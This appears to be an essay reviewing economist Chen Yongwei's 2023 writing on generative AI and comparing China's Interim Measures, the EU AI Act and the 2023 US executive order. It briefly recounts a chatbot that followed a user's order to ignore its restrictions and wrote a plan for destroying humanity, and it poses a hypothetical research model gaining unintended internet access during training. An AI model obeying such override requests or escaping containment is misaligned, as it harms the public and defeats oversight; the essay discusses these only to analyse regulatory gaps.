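# Chen Yongwei on AI regulation in China, the European Union and the United States

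## Who Chen Yongwei is and what he writes about

Chen Yongwei (陈永伟) is a Chinese economist who writes on artificial intelligence (AI), digital platforms and competition policy. He heads the research department of *Comparative Studies* (《比较》), a Beijing journal of economics and public policy. In early 2023, a few months after the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, he wrote a long paper on generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound, video or code, and included policy advice for China. The paper predates the broad AI rules that China, the United States and the European Union each adopted over the next year and a half. China published its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the Interim Measures) on 13 July 2023. President Biden signed an executive order on AI (the 2023 US order) on 30 October 2023. The European Union's regulation on AI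 (the EU AI Act) is dated 13 June 2024.

### An economist of platforms and competition

The paper, Chen's *超越 ChatGPT* ("Beyond ChatGPT"), appeared in the third 2023 issue of Shandong University's journal of philosophy and social sciences. Most of its seventeen pages cover how the technology works, where consumers and firms might use it and what could go wrong. It discusses law in less than a page, after longer passages on industrial policy and jobs. This is roughly what one would expect from an economist, and it limits how much readers can learn from it about particular statutes.

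Chen cites five of his own earlier publications there, which give a fair idea of his interests. In 2018 he published a survey of the economic literature on AI in the journal of Dongbei University of Finance and Economics and, with Xu Duo, an article in *Comparative Studies* on AI and employment. In 2022 he published three more, one on "killer acquisitions", one with Cheng Hua on the economy of the metaverse (shared virtual worlds), and one on Web 3.0, a loose name for a proposed next generation of the internet.

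A killer acquisition is a large company's purchase of a promising start-up, often to stop it growing into a rival. Chen returned to the subject in 2023, writing that Microsoft and Google had turned to partnerships with smaller innovative firms because regulators had begun to watch such purchases closely. Microsoft's arrangement with OpenAI gave it no controlling stake, which made the deal hard for competition authorities to classify. Chen also asked whether Microsoft's bundling of ChatGPT with its Azure cloud service amounted to tying, and whether Google favoured itself by connecting its Bard chatbot to its search engine. He did not pursue either question because he thought both raised the same kind of issue as ordinary platform cases.

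Chen revised his earlier view of which jobs machines are most likely to replace. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated how easily machines could replace people in each of 702 American occupations. Chen lists his 2018 article with Xu among the many studies that applied their framework. Those studies agreed that jobs needing little education were the most exposed. By 2023 he seriously doubted this, because he thought generative AI threatened well-paid office workers too. He handles the evidence a little loosely. He compares ten occupations that the magazine *Business Insider* listed as threatened with Frey and Osborne's figures, and writes that the skilled ones had all looked safe in 2013. But his own table gives accountants a 94 per cent chance of replacement and market research analysts 61 per cent.

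*Comparative Studies* has continued to publish on AI regulation. Its first issue of 2025 included *从伦理到法律* ("From Ethics to Law") by the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who argues that people often exaggerate the need for new rules on AI but that some generally applicable ones are necessary (Chesterman, 2025). This is evidence of the journal's interest in the subject, not of Chen's opinion.

Chen Yongwei can easily be confused with Chen Yunwei (陈云伟), whose name differs by one character and who works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' documentation centre in Chengdu. Chen Yunwei co-wrote *人工智能监管政策与措施的国际比较及启示* (Wang, Chen and Xiong, 2024), which compares AI regulation in the European Union, the United States and Britain and draws lessons for China.

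### Generative AI and general-purpose technology

Chen defines generative AI by contrast with what he calls analytical AI. An analytical system learns from data to extract information or make forecasts, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. A generative system can also forecast, but it can produce content that differs from the examples it learned from. It builds a statistical model of how its training examples are distributed and then draws new examples from that model. ChatGPT does this with text by predicting the next words from the words so far. For diffusion models, a popular type for images, developers add noise to the training pictures step by step until only noise remains, and the model learns to reverse the steps. It can then turn fresh noise into a new picture.

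The distinction matters to Chen because he expects generative AI to have much larger economic effects than predictive AI. Economists had grown used to calling AI a "prediction machine", after a 2018 book by Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. In Chen's account, such a machine could seldom complete a task alone and mostly assisted a human decision-maker. A generative system can combine several steps of a production process and deliver the result without a human decision in between.

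The distinction between the two is less clear than that. Chen's table of generative products includes AlphaFold2, from Google's DeepMind laboratory, and gives its use as predicting how proteins fold. This matters little to an economist but more to a regulator, whose definition decides which companies have duties.

China's regulators tried two definitions of generative AI. In April 2023 they released a stricter version of the Interim Measures for comment (the April draft). It defined generative AI as technology that generates text, pictures, sound, video, code and other content on the basis of "algorithms, models, rules", according to Han Kun Law Offices' *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), which compares the draft with the final text. Read literally, this covers a program that only fills in fixed templates. Such a program has learned nothing from data and falls outside Chen's definition.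 The final wording is narrower on this point. It defines generative AI technology as models and related techniques that can generate content such as text, pictures, audio and video, according to the official questions and answers on the measures, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*. Neither definition rests on Chen's contrast between generative and analytical AI.

Chen also calls AI a general-purpose technology, a term he takes from the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who wrote about such technologies in 1995. A general-purpose technology is used across the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Electricity is the usual example. Such a wide range of uses helps growth but makes rules harder to draft. In *欧盟《人工智能法案》*, a commentary on the EU AI Act, Bertin Martens, a senior fellow at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, writes that people can adapt the newest language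 models to almost any use, so it is hard to assess every risk or write a rule for every application.

The Chinese word 通用 ("general" or "general-purpose") also appears in related terms with different meanings. Artificial general intelligence is AI that can handle a very wide range of tasks instead of one speciality, and Chen thinks generative AI may be a turning point on the way to it. The EU AI Act has a legal category of "general-purpose AI models", and the Chinese translation, European Parliament and Council's *欧盟《人工智能法》译文全文* (2024), uses the same word for it. A technology such as electricity can be general-purpose in the economists' sense without being either of these.

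### His texts and the dates of the rules

Chen gives access dates for most of the web pages he cites in "Beyond ChatGPT", and the date is always 27 February 2023. The contents fit that date, since the newest model in his table is LLaMA, which Meta released that month, and he doesn't mention GPT-4, which OpenAI released in mid-March. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the April draft on 11 April and took comments until 10 May, according to *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a forum of experts on Chinese technology policy from DigiChina at Stanford University. Chen therefore did his research about six weeks before even the draft was issued.

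Chen published a second paper on AI in a journal's sixth issue of 2023. He may have known the April draft of the Interim Measures by then, but both papers came out before the final version, so he cannot have been commenting on that text in either.

| Date | Chen's texts | The rules |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | | The European Commission proposes the EU AI Act |
| 27 February 2023 | Chen consults the web pages he cites in "Beyond ChatGPT" (published in issue 3 of 2023) | |
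| 11 April 2023 | | China's internet regulator issues the April draft |
| 2023, issue 6 | Chen's second paper appears | |
| 13 July 2023 | | China's internet regulator publishes the final Interim Measures |
| 15 August 2023 | | The Interim Measures take effect |
| 30 October 2023 | | President Biden signs the 2023 US order |
| 13 March 2024 | | The European Parliament votes for the EU AI Act |
| 13 June 2024 | | Date of the EU AI Act |

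Chen names four existing sets of Chinese provisions that bear on generative AI, covering recommendation algorithms, online audio and video, the management of online content, and "deep synthesis", the regulators' term for synthetic media such as face-swapped video. The deep synthesis provisions had only just come into force. He discusses no foreign AI rules, although the European Commission had proposed its own almost two years earlier.

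Chen writes in the paper that the market for generative AI has no legal barriers to entry at all. China's regulator had not yet proposed a dedicated rule for that market when he wrote this, so he was not judging the Interim Measures.

Searches for newspaper columns by Chen on the Interim Measures and on the EU AI Act turned up none.

### A ministerial rule, a regulation and a presidential order

Much of the argument over AI rules concerns prior regulation, meaning rules that a provider must meet before or while it offers a product. For example, a drug company must win approval before it can sell a medicine. The alternative is liability, under which a company sells first and pays if its product harms someone, and governments usually mix the two. Prior regulation costs every provider money from the start, including those whose products would never have hurt anyone. Liability spares those providers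 the expense, but it applies only after someone has been harmed, and it does little for the victims if the company cannot pay.

A government must choose a legal form for any rule, and that form determines whom the rule binds and how easily a later government can undo it. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, an overview of AI rules up to early 2026, finds that China, the European Union and the United States all want to balance AI's promise against its risks but differ in regulatory philosophy and institutional design. The three instruments here also differ a good deal in legal form.

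Ministries and agencies issued the Interim Measures, and China's legislature did not vote on them. The Chinese text, Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), records how they were adopted. The internet regulator approved the measures at a meeting on 23 May 2023. Six other bodies, from the national planning commission to the broadcasting authority, consented, and the heads of all seven signed the order on 10 July. The regulator put it on its website on 13 July, the date shown on Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023). The measures rest on statutes that the legislature had already passed, including the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. They bind companies but rank below those statutes, and the bodies that issued them can amend or replace them without going back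 to the legislature. The word "interim" in the title marks them as provisional.

An EU regulation has higher legal standing and is harder to change. The European Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, must agree on the text. Unlike a directive, which each country must first write into national law, a regulation directly binds firms in all 27 member states, as well as firms from outside the Union that sell there. To amend it, the Commission must propose a change and both institutions must agree again.

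The 2023 US order was an instruction from the president to federal agencies. Congress did not vote on it, and it could not give the president or the agencies any powers beyond those they already had under the Constitution and existing statutes. Such orders affect companies mainly through what the agencies then do. A president can issue one quickly because it needs only one signature, and the next president can cancel it just as quickly, as President Trump did in January 2025.

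These differences bear on the common claim that the EU regulated AI first. The Council of the EU's page *Artificial intelligence act* describes the regulation as "the world's first law on artificial intelligence". By June 2024, however, China's Interim Measures had been in force for ten months, and Chen had listed Chinese rules on algorithms and synthetic media more than a year before that. The Council's claim is true only if "law" means an act of a legislature and excludes ministry rules. The editors who introduced the Chinese version of Martens's commentary more cautiously called the EU AI Act the first comprehensive law on AI.

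## How he weighs innovation against risk

Chen makes the same argument in both of his 2023 papers. Generative AI is probably a general-purpose technology, so its benefits should reach most of the economy. China needs those benefits for growth and to keep up with foreign competitors. The government should therefore use industrial policy to remove whatever holds Chinese developers back. The technology will also cause harm, and Chen wants separate policies to deal with that. In "Beyond ChatGPT" he calls for development and regulation together, and he never suggests slowing the research.

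### The case for promoting AI

Chen starts with consumers. In textbook economics, a consumer's welfare depends on the quantity, quality and variety of the products she consumes, and on her free time. Chen expects generative AI to improve all four. In industry, he expects it to speed up automation, produce new ideas by combining existing knowledge, and supply cheap artificial data for training other systems.

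Some of his most striking examples need qualification. He cites an estimate that a new drug takes an average of 12 years and $2.6 billion to develop, and reports that Insilico Medicine used generative AI to develop a compound against fibrosis in 21 days. The 21 days cover the design of a molecule but not the clinical trials, so they are not comparable with the 12 years. He also writes that labelling a picture by hand costs $6 and a synthetic one costs six cents, a comparison that comes from a company selling synthetic data.

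Chen does not estimate the overall economic effect of all this, and economists still disagree about it. Huang Yiping (2026), in *AI对经济意味着什么*, recalls the "Solow paradox", in which computers had spread almost everywhere before the productivity statistics showed much gain. Liu Yuanchun, president of Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, sees wide disagreement over how much AI will raise productivity, when and how, according to 紫牛新闻's *AI新经济开始了* (2026).

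The best-known low estimate of AI's effect on productivity comes from Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. He multiplies the share of work tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on each. 潮新闻's *AI给人类世界带来了什么，听听诺奖得主怎么说* (2026) reports his conclusion that AI will add at most 0.71 per cent to total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) over ten years. The article's rounded inputs, 5 per cent of tasks and savings of 15 to 20 per cent, give a slightly higher 0.75 to 1 per cent, which is still very little for a general-purpose technology.

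Du Yang, a labour economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, gives a far higher estimate than Acemoglu. According to Zhou Fang (2026), in *AI浪潮下，中国发展经济学如何面对大量全新课题？*, Du puts the gain in labour productivity at about one percentage point a year, with roughly a fifth of urban workers already using AI at work. The two measures differ, since labour productivity also rises when firms buy more equipment, but that alone can hardly explain a more than tenfold gap. Acemoglu's result depends heavily on the 5 per cent figure, which looks too low now that AI can do so many more kinds of work.

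Chen has a second reason for industrial policy, which would hold even if the gains were modest. He writes that foreign teams, mostly at large companies, invented nearly all the main training methods, and that China is weak in advanced chips. The methods are open to anyone, but he fears that a country that only borrows them could be cut off or get stuck following a path that others chose. He cites as a warning the Soviet Union, which damaged its own research by trying to copy the American semiconductor industry in the 1960s.

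Chen is fairly liberal about what the state should do. He prefers industrial policy that creates conditions in which good firms win, rather than policy that picks winners, and cites research that finds this more efficient. After ChatGPT's success, some local governments offered support to companies building rivals to it. Chen thinks this was a mistake, because the technology was changing quickly and the money would tie firms to one design. He would spend it on computing power, cloud networks and Chinese open-source platforms instead. He also wants an independent agency, modelled on the American defence research agency DARPA, to choose key projects and bring together researchers from companies, institutes and government. He does not discuss the difficulty that this agency would also have to pick some winners.

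### Seven harms and their remedies

Chen lists seven kinds of harm, but the policy proposals later in the paper do not fully match them.

| Harm | Chen's main concern | His remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Generative AI threatens educated office workers | More service jobs and flexible work, lifelong training, training loans secured on future wages |
| Inequality | Wages fall in replaceable jobs while leading AI companies profit | Income support from a tax on companies that develop or use AI; perhaps a universal basic income later |
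| Monopoly | Training costs keep out nearly all but the largest firms | Antitrust guidelines and judicial interpretations |
| Intellectual property | Developers train on other people's work without permission; the status of AI output is unclear | New legal rules, soon |
| Safety and privacy | Convincing falsehoods, fraud, leaks of personal data | Existing law first, new law only for the gaps |
| Ethics | Bias, and offensive or dangerous answers | None specific to it |
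| Energy | Electricity use and carbon emissions from training | None specific to it |

Chen's best evidence on jobs is a study by Ali Zarifhonarvar of how far ChatGPT might affect different occupations. Zarifhonarvar classed 95 of 126 professional occupations as fully affected, but none of the 51 elementary ones. Chen also calculates that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, used 190,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity and released 149 tonnes of carbon dioxide. He expects this burden to become enormous as companies race to build larger models, yet oddly he leaves it out of his policies. He does want planners to think about where they put computing centres, but for reasons of cost.

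Chen's legal proposals cover only three areas. In intellectual property, he wants new rules quickly to define when training on other people's work is fair use and when it is infringement, and to set out the rights and responsibilities of everyone involved. He thinks protection for AI output should depend on tests such as novelty and on a practical balance of interests. For false information, safety and privacy, he wants the authorities to try interpreting existing law before adding to it, because AI changes so fast that legislation will always lag. In competition policy, he sees no need to amend the law for now, and wants officials to learn from individual cases and then issue guidelines and judicial interpretations.

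His tax proposal fits poorly with his other proposals. The state would be paying to spread AI while giving a tax break to companies that used less of it and hired people instead. Other ways of sharing the gains would avoid this conflict. Sharon Goldman (2026) reports in *奥尔特曼称超级智能太强大,需推行“新政”* that in April 2026 OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund and a shorter working week. A wealth fund could pay people who lose their jobs without rewarding firms for turning down a useful tool.

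Chen does not discuss loss of human control over AI in "Beyond ChatGPT", and it is not among the seven harms. The closest he comes is an anecdote in the passage on ethics about a user who told ChatGPT to ignore its restrictions and write a plan for destroying humanity, which it did. Chen classifies this as inappropriate speech, which is reasonable for a chatbot that could only write text. When he writes about control, he means China's control over its own technology, which he thinks dependence on foreign methods would weaken.

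The omission is more noticeable now than it was in early 2023. Bai Xueshi recounts in *人工智能经济学* (2026) that President Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for AI to remain always under human control. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued for putting safety first in any work on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Simon Chesterman also goes further than Chen in an article in Chen's journal, where he writes that human control requires limits on the types of AI system that people may develop.

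### Why few firms can enter the market

The argument about monopoly is the most original part of the paper. It begins with a table of twenty well-known generative AI products, from which Chen concludes that a few technology giants dominate the field. The table only partly supports this. Google and its DeepMind laboratory, Facebook and Microsoft made thirteen of the products, one of them jointly with the chip company Nvidia. Smaller companies made the other seven, including ChatGPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion, two of the products that started the boom.

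He then argues that so few companies compete because of the cost. No law stops others, and both the training methods and the Transformer, the design behind most language models, are public. But Microsoft built a cluster of 10,000 specialised chips so that OpenAI could train GPT-3. The training compute (the total number of calculations used to train a model) was about 3 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the usual unit. A machine doing a quadrillion calculations a second would have needed almost ten years to finish.

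Chen says this challenges a common reading of the American economist William Baumol. In 1982 Baumol set out a theory of contestable markets, in which even a single seller behaves well if rivals can easily enter. Some later scholars took this to mean that a market is contestable as long as no legal or administrative barrier protects it. Chen replies that high costs can keep rivals out just as well.

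Baumol's original theory largely supports Chen, but it distinguishes costs that an entrant can recover when it leaves from costs that it can't, a distinction Chen leaves out. Suppose a newcomer could earn $30 million before the established firm cuts its prices. If it spends $100 million on machines that it can resell for $90 million, it comes out $20 million ahead, so it enters. If it spends the same sum on training a model that nobody will buy, it would lose $70 million, so it stays away. The threat of entry disciplines the established firm only in the first case. Chips and data centres keep some resale value, but much of the spending on a training run cannot be recovered.

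Events since then have been mixed for Chen's argument. Anyone can now download capable models and build products on them without paying to train one. Meta has released the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of its Llama models. The French company Mistral has released the weights of many of its models, and the Chinese company Moonshot released those of Kimi K2 in 2025. Mistral and Moonshot were both founded in 2023, so newcomers did enter the market after Chen wrote.

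The largest American technology companies, however, now invest far more. Their combined investment is hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of it in data centres and chips.

Chen seems to be right about companies that want to train the best models, but too pessimistic about everyone else. A start-up that needs a good model, but not the best one, can download it for free. It then depends on other companies continuing to publish their models, and one of those companies is Facebook's owner, Meta, which is itself a tech giant.

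Chen's other concern is partnerships such as Microsoft's with OpenAI. He thought that the lack of a controlling stake helped Microsoft avoid scrutiny and let it distance itself from OpenAI if something went wrong. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties later made a similar complaint to the European Commission, writing that until recently no competition authority had investigated any of Microsoft's several rounds of investment (ICCL, 2024).

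Regulators did eventually examine Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. In December 2023 the British regulator asked whether Microsoft, which held 49 per cent of OpenAI's profit-making arm, had control without an acquisition. Fortune (2023) explained that "material influence" could be enough under the British test. The US Federal Trade Commission opened a wider inquiry into such partnerships a month later, according to O'Brien (2024), in *Lina Khan takes on AI with FTC inquiry into Microsoft’s OpenAI partnership*. But the European Commission concluded that the investment did not give Microsoft control, according to a Microsoft statement that Fortune (2024) quoted. Chen had predicted the difficulty well, since the deal's structure kept it from counting as a takeover in Brussels.

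Chen Yongwei's reliance on antitrust cases is a weak remedy for the barrier he identifies, the cost of training. If training is simply expensive, no company has broken a rule and an antitrust authority has nothing to punish. His own plans for public investment in computing power would do more to help newcomers, but he does not present them as an answer to this problem. Wang Lei (2026), in *生成式人工智能垄断风险及其合作监管*, argues instead that large companies control the data and computing power that others need, and may restrict access to them. Regulators can act against such restrictions, and Wang wants them to combine outside supervision with self-regulation by the companies. Chen Bing and Dong Siyan (2025), in *人工智能通用大模型市场竞争治理架构探设*, also see a structural monopoly in general models. They want preventive antitrust rules, whereas Chen Yongwei would wait for cases.

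### Acting early or waiting for evidence

Chen's preference for waiting runs into a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments could easily change how it develops but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and users depend on it and change has become expensive. For example, nobody in 1900 could have listed the effects of building cities around cars, and rebuilding those cities today would be very expensive.

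Chen never mentions the Collingridge dilemma in "Beyond ChatGPT", but he answers half of it in his remarks on legislation. If lawmakers know too little and the technology keeps changing, it makes sense to extend existing laws to it and see where they fail. Guidelines and judicial interpretations are also easier to revise than statutes. Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong, so Chen's choice of legal tools is better than it may first look.

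*中国人工智能立法* (2026), a more recent essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, defends waiting on different grounds. It criticises calls for early, strict and comprehensive regulation because they lump together risks from different stages and uses of the technology. A law based on a list of fears may not suit any of those risks well.

Chen offers no answer to the problem that waiting lets the technology become entrenched, and his own account of monopoly makes that problem worse. He argues that the giants back generative AI to strengthen their existing businesses, and that few others can afford to compete. If so, every year spent collecting cases gives those companies more users and money, which will make them much stronger opponents of any eventual guidelines. He could have argued for acting early on competition and late on everything else, but he wants new rules soonest for copyright,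 where courts can still award compensation years afterwards.

*何以破解生成式人工智能监管的科林格里奇困境* (2025), an article in a Xihua University journal, seeks a middle way. Its proposal would give companies clear duties while allowing experiments and tolerating mistakes, with public participation and continuing oversight. This resembles Chen's gradual approach, except that companies would have duties from the start.

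### When the first harm could be very large

Learning from cases works when harms are frequent, visible and small enough to repair. In a copyright dispute, for example, a newspaper sues, a court rules, and the next developer knows what to do. The method is much less attractive when a single failure could be catastrophic, because there may be no chance to apply the lesson. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, Weng Chunlu (2025) draws a comparison with the Chernobyl nuclear disaster and calls for safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup protections before a similar accident happens with AI.

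Suppose a research model gains unintended access to the internet during training. The company notices, halts the work, closes the gap and starts again with better protections.

Someone who shares Chen's outlook could fairly count this as a success. The problem appeared while it was still small, and the company fixed it. Nobody needed to foresee the exact failure or write a law about it in advance.

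But all of this happens inside a laboratory, with a model that is not on sale. Chen's legal proposals deal with copyright, false or harmful content, personal data and competition. None would require the company to contain the model, stop, or tell anyone what had happened. The outcome depends on the company noticing the problem and choosing to act, and a competitor with less money or a tighter deadline might carry on.

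Leading developers already test models before release, and some have worked on safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. These checks are the private equivalent of prior regulation, but a company that does them voluntarily can stop when they become inconvenient. That is a reason for the law to require some checks on the most capable models before anything goes wrong, instead of waiting for cases to show where existing law falls short.

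## What the three sets of rules require and what he says of them

China's Interim Measures, the EU AI Act and the 2023 US order all impose duties on companies before anyone is harmed, but they apply to different companies. China's rules cover services open to the public, the EU's duties depend mostly on what an AI system is used for, and the US order's depended on the size of the model.

Chen is not known to have commented on any of the three sets of rules or compared them, so his opinion of them is unknown. His advice from early 2023 is specific enough to compare with what the governments later did, but a match does not show that he approved of the rules.

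### China: from the April draft to the Interim Measures

China's internet regulator issued the April draft alone. The ministries for science and industry and the national planning commission were among the bodies that joined it in issuing the final version in July, which differed greatly from the draft. Kawashima Fujio (2025), of Kobe University, writes in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* that the draft very strongly favoured control and that the July version shifted sharply towards innovation. The new signatories are concerned with economic growth, which may partly explain the change.

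Han Kun's comparison of the two texts shows where the regulators gave way.

| | April draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | No express exemption | Exempt if the public in China gets no service |
| Accuracy | Output must be true and accurate | Provider takes effective measures to make output more accurate |
| Training data | Provider guarantees its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Provider takes effective measures to improve them |
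| Security assessment | Every service, before it opens to the public | Only services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Unlawful output | Provider retrains the model within three months | Provider stops and removes the output, corrects the model and reports to the authorities, with no deadline for retraining |
| Users' identity | Users must give their real names | No such rule |
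| Violations that no statute covers | Up to termination of the service, with a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Up to suspension of the service, with no fine |

The exemption matters most to developers. Duan Zhichao, Cai Kemeng and Jin Jin (2023), lawyers at Han Kun, write in *平衡与发展* that it greatly reduced the burden on companies still researching a model and reassured those that wanted AI only for their own staff. The change on accuracy was just as necessary. As Chen had pointed out, a language model picks likely words and does not judge whether they are true. No provider could therefore have honestly promised the accuracy the draft demanded.

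Removing the fine softened the penalties less than it seems, though PwC China (2023), in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地*, presents the change as a better balance between technology and regulation. In both versions, officials first apply the penalties in existing statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law, and the fine covered only what those statutes missed. The maximum was about $15,000, which a large company would hardly have noticed. Officials can still order a company to suspend its chatbot, which would hurt it more.

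The regulators also added two articles that encourage AI development. The second promotes shared computing power, public platforms for training data, and Chinese innovation in chips and software. This is close to what Chen wanted the state to fund, but the article provides no budget and imposes no obligations. The final text also extends a ban on using algorithms, data or platforms for unfair competition to cover monopoly. This relates to Chen's worry about monopoly but doesn't address the cost of training.

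### What Chinese providers still have to do

The final text still places demanding duties on providers. A provider has the same legal responsibility as a producer of online content. Its service must not generate material that incites subversion, endangers national security or promotes ethnic hatred, among other things. The provider must train on data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. If it uses people to label data, it must give them clear rules and check samples of their work. Inspectors can ask where the data came from and how the algorithm works.

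The provider must complete the security assessment and file its algorithm before launch. A service needs the assessment if it has "public opinion attributes" or could mobilise society, a test vague enough to cover nearly any chatbot open to the public. Under a technical standard of February 2024, the provider draws up at least 2,000 test questions. Its staff then check a sample of at least 1,000 answers, and at least 90 per cent must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer.

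Chen was right that the market had no legal barriers to entry when he wrote, but it has had one since August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China counted 302 registered services by the end of 2024, so the barrier has not kept everybody out, though that figure excludes any firms that gave up or never applied.

Chen had also advised officials to try existing rules before writing new ones. The regulators wrote new rules in the Interim Measures but also relied on two existing sets that Chen had listed. Under the Measures, providers must follow the deep synthesis provisions for labelling and the provisions on recommendation algorithms for filing.

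### Zhang's objection

Angela Zhang, who was then a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the Interim Measures offer the Chinese public little protection and mainly help the industry. She draws on the legal scholar Richard McAdams's idea that a law can change behaviour without punishing anyone, by showing people what the state wants and helping them to coordinate. On this reading, the articles that impose no obligations may be the important ones. A crackdown on technology companies between 2020 and 2022 had unnerved investors, and the government now had reason to tell them that it wanted AI to grow.

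Zhang gives several reasons why the government would be lenient with AI companies. It invests in them, supplies them with data and buys their products. American controls on chip exports made the government keener to catch up, and the economy had been weak since early 2023. Job losses, discrimination and breaches of privacy had not become a serious threat to political stability.

Zhang's view that China regulates AI leniently seems to conflict with some of her own observations. She calls the security assessment a licensing requirement and writes that no other country had one for such services. She also reports that the authorities told Tencent and Ant Group to keep ChatGPT off their platforms, and that Apple had to remove about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store. Her account is consistent only if strictness depends on the harm in question. Zhang thinks that fear of losing control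 over public discussion was the main reason China regulated AI so early. A rule written for that purpose can strictly limit what a chatbot says about politics and still do little for someone who loses a job to it.

Chen and Zhang both expect the law to lag behind the technology. Chen accepted the lag as inevitable and concluded that officials should start with the laws they had. Zhang thinks lenient rules could worsen the lag, which could lead to accidents or even disasters. Her argument is stronger for the most powerful models, because the research exemption applies as long as a developer doesn't release its model to the public.

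### Later Chinese rules and the plan for an AI law

China has kept adding narrow rules. Since 1 September 2025, providers have had to put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file's metadata, and online platforms must check for them. An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026, with a new article that provides for support for AI research and computing power, along with ethical rules and risk monitoring. In December 2025, the internet regulator proposed rules for AI services that imitate human companions.

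China still has no general AI law. *Twenty-First Century*'s essay on Chinese AI legislation reported in June 2026 that China had committed to more research on such a law and would then draft one. On 3 November 2026, the planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). Such standards could apply to models still in development, which the Interim Measures do not cover.

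### The EU AI Act and its postponement

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, which East China University of Political Science and Law (2026) sets out for Chinese exporters in *欧盟《人工智能法》合规与风险防控研究报告*. The Act bans practices at the top level, such as social scoring and the use of software that reads employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The second level covers high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, decide who gets a loan or control a medical device. Their providers must manage risks, check data for quality and bias, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that the system complies before they sell it. Systems at the third level carry only transparency duties, such as telling chatbot users that they are talking to a machine. All other systems, such as spam filters, carry almost no duties.

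The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models because a language model has many uses. Developers of these models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model openly do not have to meet the first two requirements.

Developers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Unless the developer successfully argues that its model is an exception, it must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These rules began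 to apply in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The high-risk rules have been delayed. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices a year later. On 26 March 2026 the European Parliament voted for its version of an amendment by 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to Fudan University's *The EU AI Act's First Revision* (2026). The final amendment came out in June and took effect on 27 July. It moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also tightened the rules by banning apps that make fake nude images of people.

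The delay was partly caused by late technical standards. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law, but without one it has to work out for itself what terms like adequate human oversight mean. This is some evidence for Chen's preference for trying existing law first, since the EU wrote detailed duties and then found that companies were not ready to meet them. It does not count against all early rules, because the duties for general-purpose models, which cover far fewer companies, started on time.

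The EU mostly leaves competition to laws other than its AI rules. *欧盟人工智能监管体制研究报告* (Shanghai International Studies University, 2026) describes how the EU uses privacy and antitrust policy to limit the growth of large AI companies. Chen also wanted to deal with AI monopolies under existing competition law.

### The 2023 US order and its successors

President Biden's 111-page order applied to some private companies through the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry, although CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote that the order bound only the executive branch.

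Companies had to tell the Department of Commerce if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. They had to describe how they protected the model from theft and hand over the results of safety tests. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report it. Unlike the Chinese assessment, these requirements could not stop a company from releasing its model.

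President Biden's AI order asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, for guidelines on testing. It did not require companies to obtain a certificate, although The Markup's *The Problems Biden’s AI Order Must Address* (2023) reported that the agency would test and certify AI tools. Much depended on how the agencies carried out such instructions, which was still unclear according to experts interviewed for Henshall's *Why Biden’s AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (2023). The Department of Commerce did not propose a permanent reporting rule until September 2024 and had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

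Three days later Trump signed a replacement order directing officials to find and undo any agency actions taken under Biden's order that stood in the way of American leadership in AI. In December 2025 he signed another that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. By then California had passed a law with the same general threshold as Biden's order, 10²⁶ operations. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, though the federal government may contest it.

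### Comparing the designs

The designs also differ in when the duties begin, who enforces them and what they cost a new entrant.

| | Interim Measures | EU AI Act | 2023 US order |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they cover | Services open to the public in China | Uses of AI, and general-purpose models | Very large models and computing clusters |
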